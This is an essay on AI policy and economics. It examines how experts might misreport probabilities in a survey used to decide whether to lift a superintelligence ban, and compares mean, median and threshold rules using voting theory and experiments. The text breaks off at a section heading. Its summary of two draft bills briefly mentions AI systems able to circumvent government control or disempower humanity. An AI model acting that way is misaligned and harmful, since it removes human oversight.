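# Strategic and expressive answers when expert surveys decide AI policy

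## Expert surveys as a test for lifting a superintelligence ban

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that would outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Several AI companies say they aim to build it. Some researchers and legislators want to ban its development, and some of them would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely. An obvious way to find out whether scientists agree is a survey. A government would ask a panel of experts how likely superintelligence would be to stay under human control, combine their answers into one number, and lift the ban once the number was high enough.

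Unlike in an ordinary survey, each expert would know that their answer could help to lift or keep the ban. An expert who thinks superintelligence would probably be safe, but finds the remaining risk intolerable, could protect the ban by understating the probability of safety. No government appears to use a survey in this way, so the problem is how to design one that experts would answer honestly.

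### What the proposals require

The best-known wording of the consensus condition comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which is one sentence long. The signatories, among them the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support.

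The sentence does not specify which scientists count toward the consensus, whether employees of AI companies are among them, what question they would answer, how many would have to agree, or who would do the counting. It also does not define how much risk "safely" allows, so a scientist who puts the chance of disaster at one in fifty could reasonably answer yes or no.

It may be unfair to ask more of an open letter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, describes it in Hardin as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". On that reading, "consensus" is shorthand for good evidence, and a regulator would examine the evidence instead of counting how many experts agree. But somebody must still judge whether the measures are adequate, so the question of whose judgement counts remains. The condition also has some public support: in a national US poll that the institute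 released with the Statement, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The legislators who took up the cause in 2026 mostly left the condition out. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Its ban on superintelligence is permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. A board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence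 Act*, contains no condition for lifting the ban and no survey. The board could presumably influence the rules that end the pause, but even a unanimous board would not end the ban. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

An earlier Sanders bill, a March 2026 proposal for a moratorium on building data centers for AI, came closer to the Statement. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the consensus wording in its findings, the part of a bill that records the reasons for it. Scientific consensus was thus a reason for the restriction, but Congress kept the power to end it. The long title in the text from the U.S. Senate (2026) ties the end of the moratorium to new legislation. The operative clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders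 and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, keeps the moratorium in place until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium".

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

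ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has no expiry date, no condition for lifting the ban and no advisory board, so ending the ban would take another act of Parliament. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in certain dangerous skills of AI systems, such as cyberattack. An improvement is material if "a person with relevant expertise in the evaluation of AI capabilities" would consider it meaningful on the available evidence. A court can apply this standard by considering what a hypothetical expert would conclude, without surveying real ones. The home secretary would also have to take account of the best scientific evidence when writing the precautions, and review the reasoning behind them at least every six months.

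The two bills also differ over what they would ban. The Sanders and Casar bill covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The British draft covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or circumvent the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. An expert surveyed on the probability that "superintelligence" would stay under control would therefore be judging a different class of machine under each definition. A low probability would be less surprising under the British definition, because it covers systems already capable of escaping control.

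A draft treaty from November 2025 comes closest to making expert consensus a trigger for lifting a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. Their agreement would cap the computing power used to train AI systems and restrict some research, potentially for decades. The possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", where ASI is artificial superintelligence and alignment means making a system pursue the goals that people intend. Other possible conditions are a research field with a years-long record of solving such problems, strong controls on misuse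 and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. The draft leaves the details open. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, so consensus among scientists would be one consideration in a negotiation between governments.

The survey is a hypothetical way of making the Statement's first condition precise; none of these texts makes one the trigger for lifting a ban. Current uses of the word "consensus" suggest why a government might want one. Scher and colleagues write of a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that needs addressing. They cite an open letter, remarks by prominent individuals, and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Such evidence may be enough for a claim that modest, but a government that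 had to certify that superintelligence is safe could hardly rely on letters and quotations, and would seem to need some kind of count.

### What AI researchers have answered so far

The 38% comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. For one question, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Very high answers raise the mean but hardly affect the median, which is the middle answer. In another version of the question, about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%.

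Suppose a government subtracted these numbers from 100%, treated the results as probabilities that things go well, and lifted a ban at 90% or more. For the general question, the median answer becomes 95%, which would lift the ban, but the mean becomes 83.8%, which would keep it in place. The median for the question about control becomes exactly 90%, just enough to lift the ban. The exercise is rough, since the researchers were answering about future AI in general and not a particular plan to build superintelligence, and since people could lose control of an AI system without anything as bad as extinction following. Even so, the wording of the question and the choice of mean or median would have determined the policy even if no expert had exaggerated.

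*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This result shows what researchers want, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 5% may well favour slowing down because everything could be lost, so a government could not infer a probability from that answer.

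No ban or other decision depended on the 2023 or 2026 survey, so a respondent who slanted an answer could hope at most to influence headlines and general opinion. The surveys are therefore a fair starting point for guessing what researchers believe. They are imperfect because people can have reasons other than policy for misstating their views. They are a much weaker guide to how the same researchers would answer if a ban depended on the result.

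### Beliefs, reports and the 90% rule

In a hypothetical case, a government has banned superintelligence and appoints a panel of 101 experts. It asks each expert for the probability that superintelligence would stay under human control if developers built it. Sixty of them think the probability is 95%, and the other 41 think it is 85%.

An expert's *belief* is the probability they privately hold, here 95% or 85%, and their *report* is the answer they give. The government sees only the reports, which it combines into a single number, the *panel figure*, such as the mean or median. Under the *decision rule*, which the experts know in advance, the government lifts the ban if the panel figure is 90% or more and otherwise keeps it.

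If everyone reports honestly, the mean is

(60 × 95 + 41 × 85) / 101 = 9,185 / 101 ≈ 90.9%.

The lowest 41 of the 101 reports are all 85%, so the median, which is the 51st in order of size, is 95%. The government lifts the ban whether it uses the mean or the median, but the mean exceeds the threshold by less than one percentage point, so a few exaggerated answers could erase that margin.

This panel may not have reached a broad scientific consensus. Only 60 of its 101 members, or 59%, believe the probability of control is at least 90%, and the rest put the chance of losing control at roughly one in seven. A mean or median shows how high the answers are, but consensus, in the ordinary sense, also requires them to be close together. Agreement alone is not enough, because a panel whose members all said 50% would give the government no reason to lift the ban. The government could require both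 a high figure and a narrow spread. The single 90% threshold is a simplification, but it is enough to show the incentives.

Those incentives come from each expert's *stake*, meaning what he or she stands to gain or lose from the decision in money, career, safety or values. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company may gain financially if the ban is lifted, while a researcher who studies the dangers of AI may gain standing if it stays. But an expert's employer is a poor guide to which decision he or she would benefit from. Cappelletti reports that multiple employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the present course will most likely end in existential catastrophe. Keeping company staff off the panel would remove some financial stakes, but whatever the developers built would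 still affect every expert.

An expert's belief about the risk also doesn't determine which policy they want. The 90% line reflects how much risk the government will accept, and an expert may accept more or less. One of the sixty may want the ban to stay because they think even a 5% chance of losing control is far too high, while one of the 41 may think cures for diseases are worth a 15% chance and want it lifted. Both have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

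Suppose an expert believes 85% and wants to keep the ban. If she reports 85%, her answer is honest, though it may be wrong. If she reports 40% to pull the panel figure below 90%, she is responding *strategically*, meaning that she gives a number other than her belief to change the decision. Suppose a colleague believes 95% but reports 50% because the AI companies' conduct angers him and a high number would feel like endorsing them. He has not thought about the 90% line. He is responding *expressively*, meaning that he uses the number to show a loyalty, an attitude or a degree of alarm, whatever its effect on the decision.

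The difference would become visible if the government dropped the decision rule and collected the answers for information only. The strategic expert would no longer have a reason to say 40% and could return to 85%, while her colleague would probably still say 50%. As long as the rule stands, the government sees two low numbers and cannot tell which motive produced which, or whether either expert misreported. One person may also have both motives.

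## How exaggerated answers move an average, a median or a vote share

A false answer distorts the result more under some decision rules than under others. If an expert who believes 85% reports 0%, the panel's mean falls by almost a full point, but the median can stay the same. The number of experts at or above 90% doesn't change either, because 85% was already below that cutoff. If the same expert reports 90% instead, the mean barely moves, but the count goes up by one.

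### Three rules applied to one panel

If the panel of 101 experts reports honestly, with sixty answers of 95% and 41 of 85%, the mean is 90.9% and the answers add up to 9,185 points. A mean of 90% takes 9,090 points, so anyone who wants to keep the ban has to remove more than 95 points. One of the 41 cannot do it alone: if she reports 0%, the mean is still 90.1%. If two of them report 0%, the mean becomes

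(60 × 95 + 39 × 85 + 2 × 0) / 101 = 9,015 / 101 ≈ 89.3%,

and the ban stays.

An expert is *pivotal* if his or her report changes the decision, given everyone else's reports. If everyone reports honestly and the decision depends on the mean, nobody is pivotal. But once one of the 41 experts who believe 85% reports 0%, any of the other 40 can change the decision by reporting 74%. Much smaller exaggerations are enough if more experts join in. If all 41 report 82% instead of 85%, the mean is 89.7%, and no government could distinguish a three-point understatement from honest rounding.

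Experts who want the ban lifted have less room to exaggerate under this rule, because 90% is close to the top of the scale. To undo the two zeros they must add 75 points, and each of the sixty can add only five by going from 95% to 100%, so fifteen of them must exaggerate to cancel two colleagues on the other side. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) quotes the scientist Francis Galton's complaint in 1907 that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". With a threshold of 90%, experts who exaggerate downwards have far more of this power than those who exaggerate upwards.

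The median moves much less. The sixty highest reports are all 95%, so the median stays at 95% even if the other 41 are all 0%.

Suppose instead that the government lifts the ban if two thirds of the experts answer 90% or more. Two thirds of 101 is 67.3, so it needs 68 such answers. If everyone answers honestly, there are only 60, and the ban stays. But if eight of the other 41 experts raise their answers from 85% to 90%, the count reaches 68 and the government lifts the ban. More extreme answers have no extra effect, because 100% counts the same as 90% and 0% counts the same as 85%. The experts tempted to exaggerate are those whose honest answers are just below 90%, and a government would have trouble telling eight inflated answers from eight honest changes of mind.

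### Why a median can be safe from exaggeration

A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if an honest report serves the respondent at least as well as any other. The best-known result about medians concerns a stricter property, *strategy-proofness*, which requires this to hold whatever the other participants report. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied votes in which each participant names one preferred point on a line. He assumed that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite outcome, the peak, and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction.

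Louis and colleagues use the example of setting the temperature in a shared office. If the thermostat follows the mean of everyone's requests, a worker who wants 22 degrees and expects a mean of 20 should ask for 30. If it follows the median, she should ask for 22. Suppose she does, and the median is 20. Asking for 25 or 30 instead would leave the temperature at 20, because her request would still be above the median. She could change the temperature only by asking for less than 20, which could only move it further from what she wants. Likewise, a worker who wants less than 20 could only raise the temperature by misreporting. The worker whose request is the median already has the temperature he likes, so none of them can gain by misreporting.

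Moulin also proved a converse. If a rule is strategy-proof, treats all participants alike, and never chooses an outcome when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody, then it is a median of the participants' reports and some fixed ballots. The designer adds these ballots, often called phantom votes, in advance, and there is one fewer of them than there are participants.

The idea behind the converse is that an expert can safely answer honestly only if the other ballots set a lower and an upper limit on the outcome. If her report lies between the limits, it becomes the outcome, and if it lies outside them, the outcome is the nearer limit. How far outside it lies must make no difference, since otherwise she could gain by exaggerating more. The mean fails this test because, on a panel of 101, every additional point in a report moves the mean by 1/101 of a point, all the way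 to the end of the scale.

The two-thirds rule fits Moulin's description of strategy-proof rules. At least 68 of 101 reports reach 90% exactly when the 34th-lowest report does. That report is the median of the 101 real ballots plus 67 phantom ballots at 0% and 33 at 100%. The choice of phantoms determines how large a group must be to push the outcome past a given point. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) link Moulin's description to an equivalent one based on these groups, called winning coalitions.

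### The median survey is still a vote on policy

Eight experts could gain by inflating their answers even though the two-thirds rule is strategy-proof, because Moulin's theorem is about honest reports of a *peak*, the outcome a person wants, and the government is asking for a *belief*. The two are the same for an expert who simply wants the panel figure to match what she believes, but they can differ for an expert with a stake in the decision, who cares only about which side of the 90% line the figure falls on.

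Suppose ten of the sixty experts whose real estimate is 95% consider a 5% risk of losing control unacceptable, so they report 89% instead. Together with the 41 reports of 85%, that makes 51 reports below 90%, so the median drops from 95% to 89% and the ban stays. Nobody's belief has changed, and nobody has given an extreme answer. If only nine experts had done this, the median would still be 95%. A newspaper would naturally describe the drop as a loss of confidence among scientists, when ten people had expressed a view about acceptable risk.

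The median removes one kind of misreporting. An expert who believes 85% and wants to keep the ban has a reason to report 0% under the mean, but under the median her honest 85% has the same effect. The only experts with a reason to misreport are those whose belief and preferred policy fall on opposite sides of the 90% line, such as the ten above, or one of the 41 who would accept a 15% risk for the sake of new medicines. But if all of these experts misreport, the median reaches 90% exactly when at least 51 of the 101 want the ban lifted, so the survey becomes a majority vote on the ban even though its answers look like probabilities.

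Experts' views on policy may be worth having too, but the government could ask for them directly. It would then at least know what the answers meant, and it could decide whether researchers should have more say than other citizens over how much risk is acceptable.

### Why averaging drives reports to the extremes

So far only a few experts have exaggerated while the rest stayed honest. If everyone responds strategically, each expert's best report depends on the others' reports. The reports are in equilibrium when no expert can gain by changing only their own. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out what an equilibrium looks like under the mean, assuming single-peaked preferences that all participants know.

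On a panel of 101, each participant's report can add between 0 and about 0.99 points to the mean. If the mean would be above her target even if she reports 0%, she should report 0%. If it would be below her target even if she reports 100%, she should report 100%. In the narrow range between these cases, she should report the exact number that brings the mean to her target. In equilibrium, then, everyone whose target is below the final mean reports 0% and everyone whose target is above it reports 100%. Only participants whose target equals the final mean can have a reason to answer in between.

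Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium mean is unique, and illustrate it with four voters whose targets are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. All four exaggerate, two by voting 0% and two by voting 100%, but the exaggerations cancel and the outcome is 50%, the same as the average of honest votes.

They do not cancel on the panel of 101, even if every expert has the rather innocent aim of making the panel figure equal to his or her own belief. The sixty who believe 95% all report 100%. The 41 who believe 85% can then bring the mean to exactly 85%, for instance if 25 of them report 100%, one reports 85% and fifteen report 0%:

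(85 × 100 + 1 × 85 + 15 × 0) / 101 = 8,585 / 101 = 85%.

The 41 have the result they want, and the 60 can't raise the mean any further because they already answer 100%. Honest answers would have averaged 90.9% and lifted the ban, but the ban stays at the equilibrium mean. The minority wins because its members can answer up to 85 points below what they believe, while the majority can answer only five points above.

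The equilibrium under the mean is the same number that honest participants would produce under one of Moulin's rules, a median with phantom ballots spaced evenly along the scale at 1/101, 2/101 and so on up to 100/101. A government that averages strategic answers therefore gets that same number, but it learns very little about what each expert believes, because most of the reports are 0% or 100%.

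Renault and Trannoy see the weight that averaging gives to minorities as a merit. Their examples are mostly about dividing money, such as school funds that two religious communities both pay into. If each community cares only about its own schools, the median gives everything to the larger one, while the mean leaves the smaller one with a share. A ban can't be divided like this, so on a safety panel the same weight gives a minority the power to block.

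They also consider limiting the permitted votes to keep a minority from gaining too much. For example, the government could accept only answers between 50% and 100%. Holding the mean below 90% would then take 21 experts answering 50% against 80 answering 100%, instead of 11 answering 0% against 90 answering 100%. But an expert who believes the figure is 30% could not answer truthfully.

Another precaution is to discard the highest and lowest reports before averaging, as some interest-rate panels and sports judges do. If the government dropped the ten highest and ten lowest reports, two zeros would no longer affect the honest panel's result, and twelve of the 41 experts would have to report 0% to keep the ban. Trimming helps against a handful of exaggerators, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Louis and colleagues show that unless the trimming leaves only the median, all participants,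 with at most one exception, still report extreme values in equilibrium. They look for equilibria in which no *group* could gain by changing its reports together, because the calculation discards a lone outlier. If fifteen experts report 0%, for example, it drops ten of the zeros and counts the other five.

### How a small minority can block a consensus

Suppose that, to test for consensus, the government lifts the ban only if the mean answer is at least 90% and the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their mean, is at most ten points. The honest panel passes, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

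Now suppose that four of the 41 report 10% and all sixty of the others report 100%. The four remove 300 points, the sixty add 300, and the mean stays at 90.9%. But the reports now range from 10% to 100%, and the standard deviation has risen to 17.9. Exaggerations in opposite directions have canceled out in the mean while increasing the spread. Observers would see a sharply divided field, although the experts' actual beliefs are only ten points apart.

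It takes even less to fail the test. A single expert who reports 0% on the otherwise honest panel leaves the mean at 90.1% but raises the standard deviation to 10.2, and the ban stays. The other hundred could still get it lifted by all giving the same high number. If two experts reported 0%, the remaining 99 could not. Even if they all gave the same number, just high enough for a mean of 90%, the standard deviation would be almost 13.

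The table shows, for each rule, the smallest number of experts who can settle the matter whatever everyone else on the panel reports.

| Rule for lifting the ban | Decision on honest reports | Experts who can keep the ban | Experts who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median at least 90% | Lift | 51 | 51 |
| Two thirds of reports at least 90% | Keep | 34 | 68 |
| Mean at least 90%, without the ten highest and ten lowest reports | Lift | 19 | 83 |
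| Mean at least 90% | Lift | 11 | 91 |
| Mean at least 90% and standard deviation at most ten points | Lift | 2 | 100 |

The closer a rule comes to requiring consensus in the everyday sense, the fewer experts it takes to block a finding of consensus by pretending to disagree. Experts who want the ban lifted have no equivalent tactic, because they cannot fake the other experts' agreement.

Supporters of a ban may accept this rule because it errs towards keeping the ban, which makes sense if wrongly lifting it could be catastrophic and wrongly keeping it would do much less harm. Two dissenters who sincerely think that control is impossible might then deserve a veto, but the rule gives the same veto to two people who only claim to think so. A government could partly protect against this by measuring spread differently, for instance by the gap between the 26th and the 76th report. On the honest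 panel, a group smaller than 26 could not widen that gap just by reporting 0%. But the measure would also miss up to 25 honest dissenters at 0%, which is a lot of dissent to overlook when declaring a consensus.

### Laboratory tests of the three kinds of rule

Economists have run experiments to test whether people exaggerate as the theory predicts. They usually give each participant a target number, let a group vote on a number, and pay each participant more the closer the result is to his or her target. The experimenters therefore know what an honest vote would be, whereas a government surveying real experts would not. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, assigned preferences in this way to study votes on the quantity of a public good when the mean vote set the quantity, because theorists disagreed about how much people would distort their votes.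 According to Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, participants in this and several other experiments tended towards the extremes when the best strategy was easy to see.

De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, tested the mean by having 168 students in Milan vote in groups of 21 on a scale from 0 to 20, for 25 rounds. Among students who knew how the targets were spread over the scale, 44.4% of votes were at the extreme on the voter's own side, and only 8.9% matched the voter's target. (These figures leave out targets of 0, 10 and 20, for which the honest and the strategic vote are the same.) Many participants therefore exaggerated only partway or made mistakes. Students with targets near the ends of the scale voted for the extreme 58% of the time,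 compared with 23% for those with targets near the middle. Most of the participants studied economics and 38% had taken a course in game theory, which may have helped them spot the strategy.

Experience also seems to help people vote strategically. Puppe and Rollmann had 120 participants in Karlsruhe divide 100 units of money among three projects, in groups of five. When the mean of the votes decided the division, only 6.2% of votes were honest. When participants did not know one another's targets, honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, leaving out one role for which honesty was the best strategy. A survey on superintelligence might take place only once, which would make it more like the first round than the fifth, but campaigners on either side could explain the arithmetic to the experts beforehand.

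Louis and colleagues compared the mean, the median and the "Olympic" mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest votes. They assigned 45 students at the University of Cyprus to each rule and had them vote in groups of five on a number from 1 to 100, for about 80 rounds. Each student had a target number, knew the targets of everyone in the group and could watch the votes change on a screen until time ran out. Votes were on average 20.3 points from the voter's target under the mean, 19.5 under the Olympic mean and 12.5 under the median. The difference between the mean and the Olympic mean was not statistically significant.

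Trimming did little to make votes more honest, and the group results mostly followed the strategic prediction. Under the mean, they were on average 4.6 points from the equilibrium and 8.5 points from what honest votes would have produced. Under the Olympic mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest votes, they were 6.3 and 9.4 points away. Trimming also moved the results away from the middle of the scale and towards the median participant's target. The later version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), concludes that trimming raises the average participant's payoff but lowers the payoff of the worst-off. In groups of five, leaving out two votes discards 40% of them, so the effects may differ in size on a panel of 101.

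People voted more honestly under the median than under the mean, though far from uniformly so. In the Cyprus experiment, participants whose target was the median of their group voted an average of 2.8 points away from it. Those with the most extreme targets missed by 18.6 points, almost the same as under the mean. Louis and colleagues suggest that these participants could hardly ever affect the result, so they had little reason to prefer one vote over another.

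Puppe and Rollmann found something similar with a rule that takes the median amount for each of three projects and scales the amounts to fit the budget. Because of the scaling, an honest vote is no longer guaranteed to be a voter's best choice. In two of their four set-ups, one participant could have gained by a clever misreport, but nobody found it. Overall, only 19% of votes were honest. The share was 30% among participants in the pivotal position and rose to 42% when they knew the others' targets. Yet about 60% of all votes would have served the voter as well as any other vote if the rest of the group had been honest. Some participants said afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others.

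In a survey on superintelligence, the median could be a fairly good summary even if many of the answers were careless or mischievous. But those same answers would be a poor basis for judging whether experts agree, so a government that chose the median because it resists exaggeration could not safely use the spread of answers to test for consensus.

Experts may well be more honest than these students. A student who votes for 100 when her target is 70 is playing a game, whereas a scientist who believes 85% and reports 0% is making a false statement about her own field, possibly under her own name. But the students in Cyprus and Karlsruhe earned about 15 euros each, and an expert has much more at stake if she thinks that lifting the ban could end in disaster, or that people will die if it stays in place.

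## What a government can learn when it interprets the answers itself

A government could run the survey without announcing a rule, discount the answers that look slanted, and then decide whether to lift the ban. Without a fixed rule, campaigners could not calculate how many false zeros would keep the ban in place. But experts who expect the government to discount their answers can adjust them to compensate.

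Economists call such answers *cheap talk*, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. The term suits a survey on superintelligence because nobody can check what an expert privately believes.

### The spiral of discounting and exaggeration

Suppose the government can choose how much research to allow, instead of only keeping or lifting the ban, and that it allows more when it thinks control is more likely. An engineer believes the probability of control is 60%. She values progress more than the government does and would like it to act as if the probability were 70%, so she has a *bias* of ten percentage points.

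If the government takes answers at face value, she reports 70%. The government works out that experts like her add ten points and starts subtracting ten. Her 70% now counts as 60%, so she reports 80%. The government subtracts twenty, and she reports 90%. Whatever the government subtracts, she gains by adding ten points more, until she reaches the top of the scale. By the time she reports 100%, colleagues with the same bias who believe 70% or 80% are reporting 100% too, so the government can no longer tell them apart.

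An honest colleague at the same company also believes 60% and reports 60%. The government, expecting the usual exaggeration, reads his answer as 50%, then 40%, then 30%. He can convey his real belief only by exaggerating as much as everyone else. A safety researcher who honestly reports 85% can also be misread. If the government thinks people in her field understate the figure by ten points, it will read her answer as 95%.

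*Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews*, a summary of the economist's research, describes the same spiral in online reviews, where readers discount extreme ratings more heavily than moderate ones and reviewers respond by exaggerating more.

### What one biased expert can convey

The spiral makes precise answers impossible, but some information may survive. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much survives when one expert knows the truth and the government knows the expert's bias.

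In their standard example, the government initially thinks every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. It wants its estimate to match the truth, while the expert wants the estimate to be ten points higher (a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1). Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and what they want it to be. The government can then believe only two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%". It estimates 15% after the low message and 65% after the high one, the middle of each range. An expert who knows the true value is exactly 30% would like the government to believe 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so she doesn't mind which message she sends. She prefers the low message if the true value is lower and the high one if it is higher, so she never gains by lying.

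The scale has no room for a third message. *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents* (Kawamura, 2007) restates the model, in which each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 40 points. Even if the lowest of three ranges had no length, the other two would need 40 and 80 points, which is more than the 100-point scale. With a bias of 25 points, the upper of two ranges would have to be 100 points longer than the lower and would fill the scale, so an expert with a bias of 25 points or more can convey nothing.

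Communication can also fail when the bias is small. If the government ignores every answer, experts have no reason to make their answers informative, and the government is then right to ignore them. Economists call this outcome babbling, and Valsecchi (2018) notes in *Learning from Experts* that it is always possible in this model. The general result is that a biased expert can reveal only which of a few ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof but showed that the theorem is correct.

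A ban is simpler than a sliding scale of permissions, because the government needs only a yes or a no. Suppose the government wants to lift the ban if the probability of control is at least 90%, and thinks an expert's estimate of that probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 70% to 100%. An expert who would accept 85% says yes whenever his estimate is at least that high. His average estimate when he says yes is 92.5%, so the government can follow his advice, although it will sometimes lift the ban when his estimate is only 86%. If he would accept 75%, the average falls to 87.5%, and the government should ignore him. A yes from an expert who insists on 97% is stronger evidence than either, because she says it only when she is almost certain.

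### Why larger polls get fewer honest answers

Each of the many experts in a survey has only part of the evidence. *Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) studies respondents who know that a policymaker will use their answers. Each respondent has one private piece of evidence, which points one way or the other, and is asked which way it points. Respondents also differ in ideology, so given the same facts, some would want a higher policy than the policymaker and others a lower one. Morgan and Stocken found that everyone can be expected to answer honestly only if the poll is small and the respondents' ideologies are similar.

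Small polls encourage honesty because a lie might move the policy further than the adviser wants. *Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) gives a formula that generalises this part of the result. If *k* advisers report honestly and the policymaker has one piece of evidence of its own, a false report moves the policy by 1/(*k* + 3) of the scale on average. An adviser gains by lying if this is less than twice the adviser's bias.

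If an adviser reports alongside two honest others, a lie from her moves the policy by 20 points. With a bias of ten points, she gains nothing by lying, because the policy would move from ten points below what she wants to ten points above it. If there are ten honest others, the same lie moves the policy by less than eight points. This brings it closer to what she wants without overshooting, so she lies. The largest bias at which she would still report honestly is 3.8 points with ten honest others and about half a point with a hundred.

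The formula also shows how few experts on a large panel might be honest. If 101 experts have biases spaced half a point apart, from 25 points below the government's position to 25 points above it, at most 13 of them can be honest at once. The rest give the answer that suits their bias whatever their evidence, so the government learns nothing from them. With 1,001 experts spread evenly over the same range, the maximum rises to 43, but its share of the panel falls from 13% to 4%.

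Morgan and Stocken find the same pattern in large polls. Respondents sort themselves into centrists, who answer honestly, and extremists, who don't. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2008), in *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling*, explain that the share of centrists shrinks towards zero as the poll grows, but their number keeps rising, so the policymaker can eventually learn everything. This works only if enough respondents lean each way. It fails if the policymaker's views are far from those of most respondents, as they might be if a very cautious government surveyed a mostly optimistic field. The result also applies to polls that can grow without limit, but only a limited number of people know enough about controlling advanced AI to be worth asking.

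An ordinary statistical reading of such a poll would give a biased estimate, and its margin of error would also be wrong because it would treat the extremists' answers as evidence. Morgan and Stocken construct estimates that correct for this, but the correction depends on knowing how respondents behave. *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2008) describes another of Morgan and Stocken's remedies, dropping respondents whose observable characteristics mark them as strongly biased. Each remaining answer then counts for more, so overshooting becomes a risk again. In a poll on superintelligence, this remedy would mean dropping researchers who have campaigned for or against a ban, some of whom may know the subject best.

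A government may even learn less if it stays free to choose its policy after seeing the answers. Morgan and Stocken compared a poll with a referendum when only two policies are possible. According to Bernhardt and colleagues' account of that work, voters in the referendum always convey some information, while respondents in the poll may be unable to convey any.

### Why consultations shrink to yes or no

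People can have reason to exaggerate even when the government wants what is best for them overall. In Kawamura's model, a local authority with this aim asks residents how much to spend on a public service. Each resident has only a small influence on the result, so those who want a little more or less than the average exaggerate, just as they would if a fixed rule averaged their answers. The authority knows this and discounts their answers.

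Residents can still convey which of several ranges their preference falls in. The ranges are narrow near the middle of the scale, where people have little reason to exaggerate, and wide towards the ends. As the number of residents grows, the two outermost ranges spread towards the middle. Together they cover 83% of the scale with two residents, 97% with ten and 99.75% with 101, by Kawamura's formula. Almost everyone in a large consultation therefore effectively says only "more" or "less", however finely the questionnaire divides the scale.

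Kawamura developed the argument in a 2011 article on why public consultations so often use binary questions. A yes-or-no question gives respondents no way to exaggerate how strongly they agree, and when there are many respondents, it loses little of the information that a finer scale could convey. His summary gives the example of YouTube, which replaced its five-star ratings with "like" and "dislike".

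The advice, like Moulin's theorem about medians, fits a survey of what experts *want* better than a survey of what they believe. Kawamura's residents also face an authority that shares their aims, whereas experts on superintelligence might oppose the government's aims. If the government asked them whether the probability of control is at least 90%, they couldn't choose how much to exaggerate, but an expert who believes it is 95% and wants to keep the ban could still say no.

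### Unknown biases and a dislike of lying

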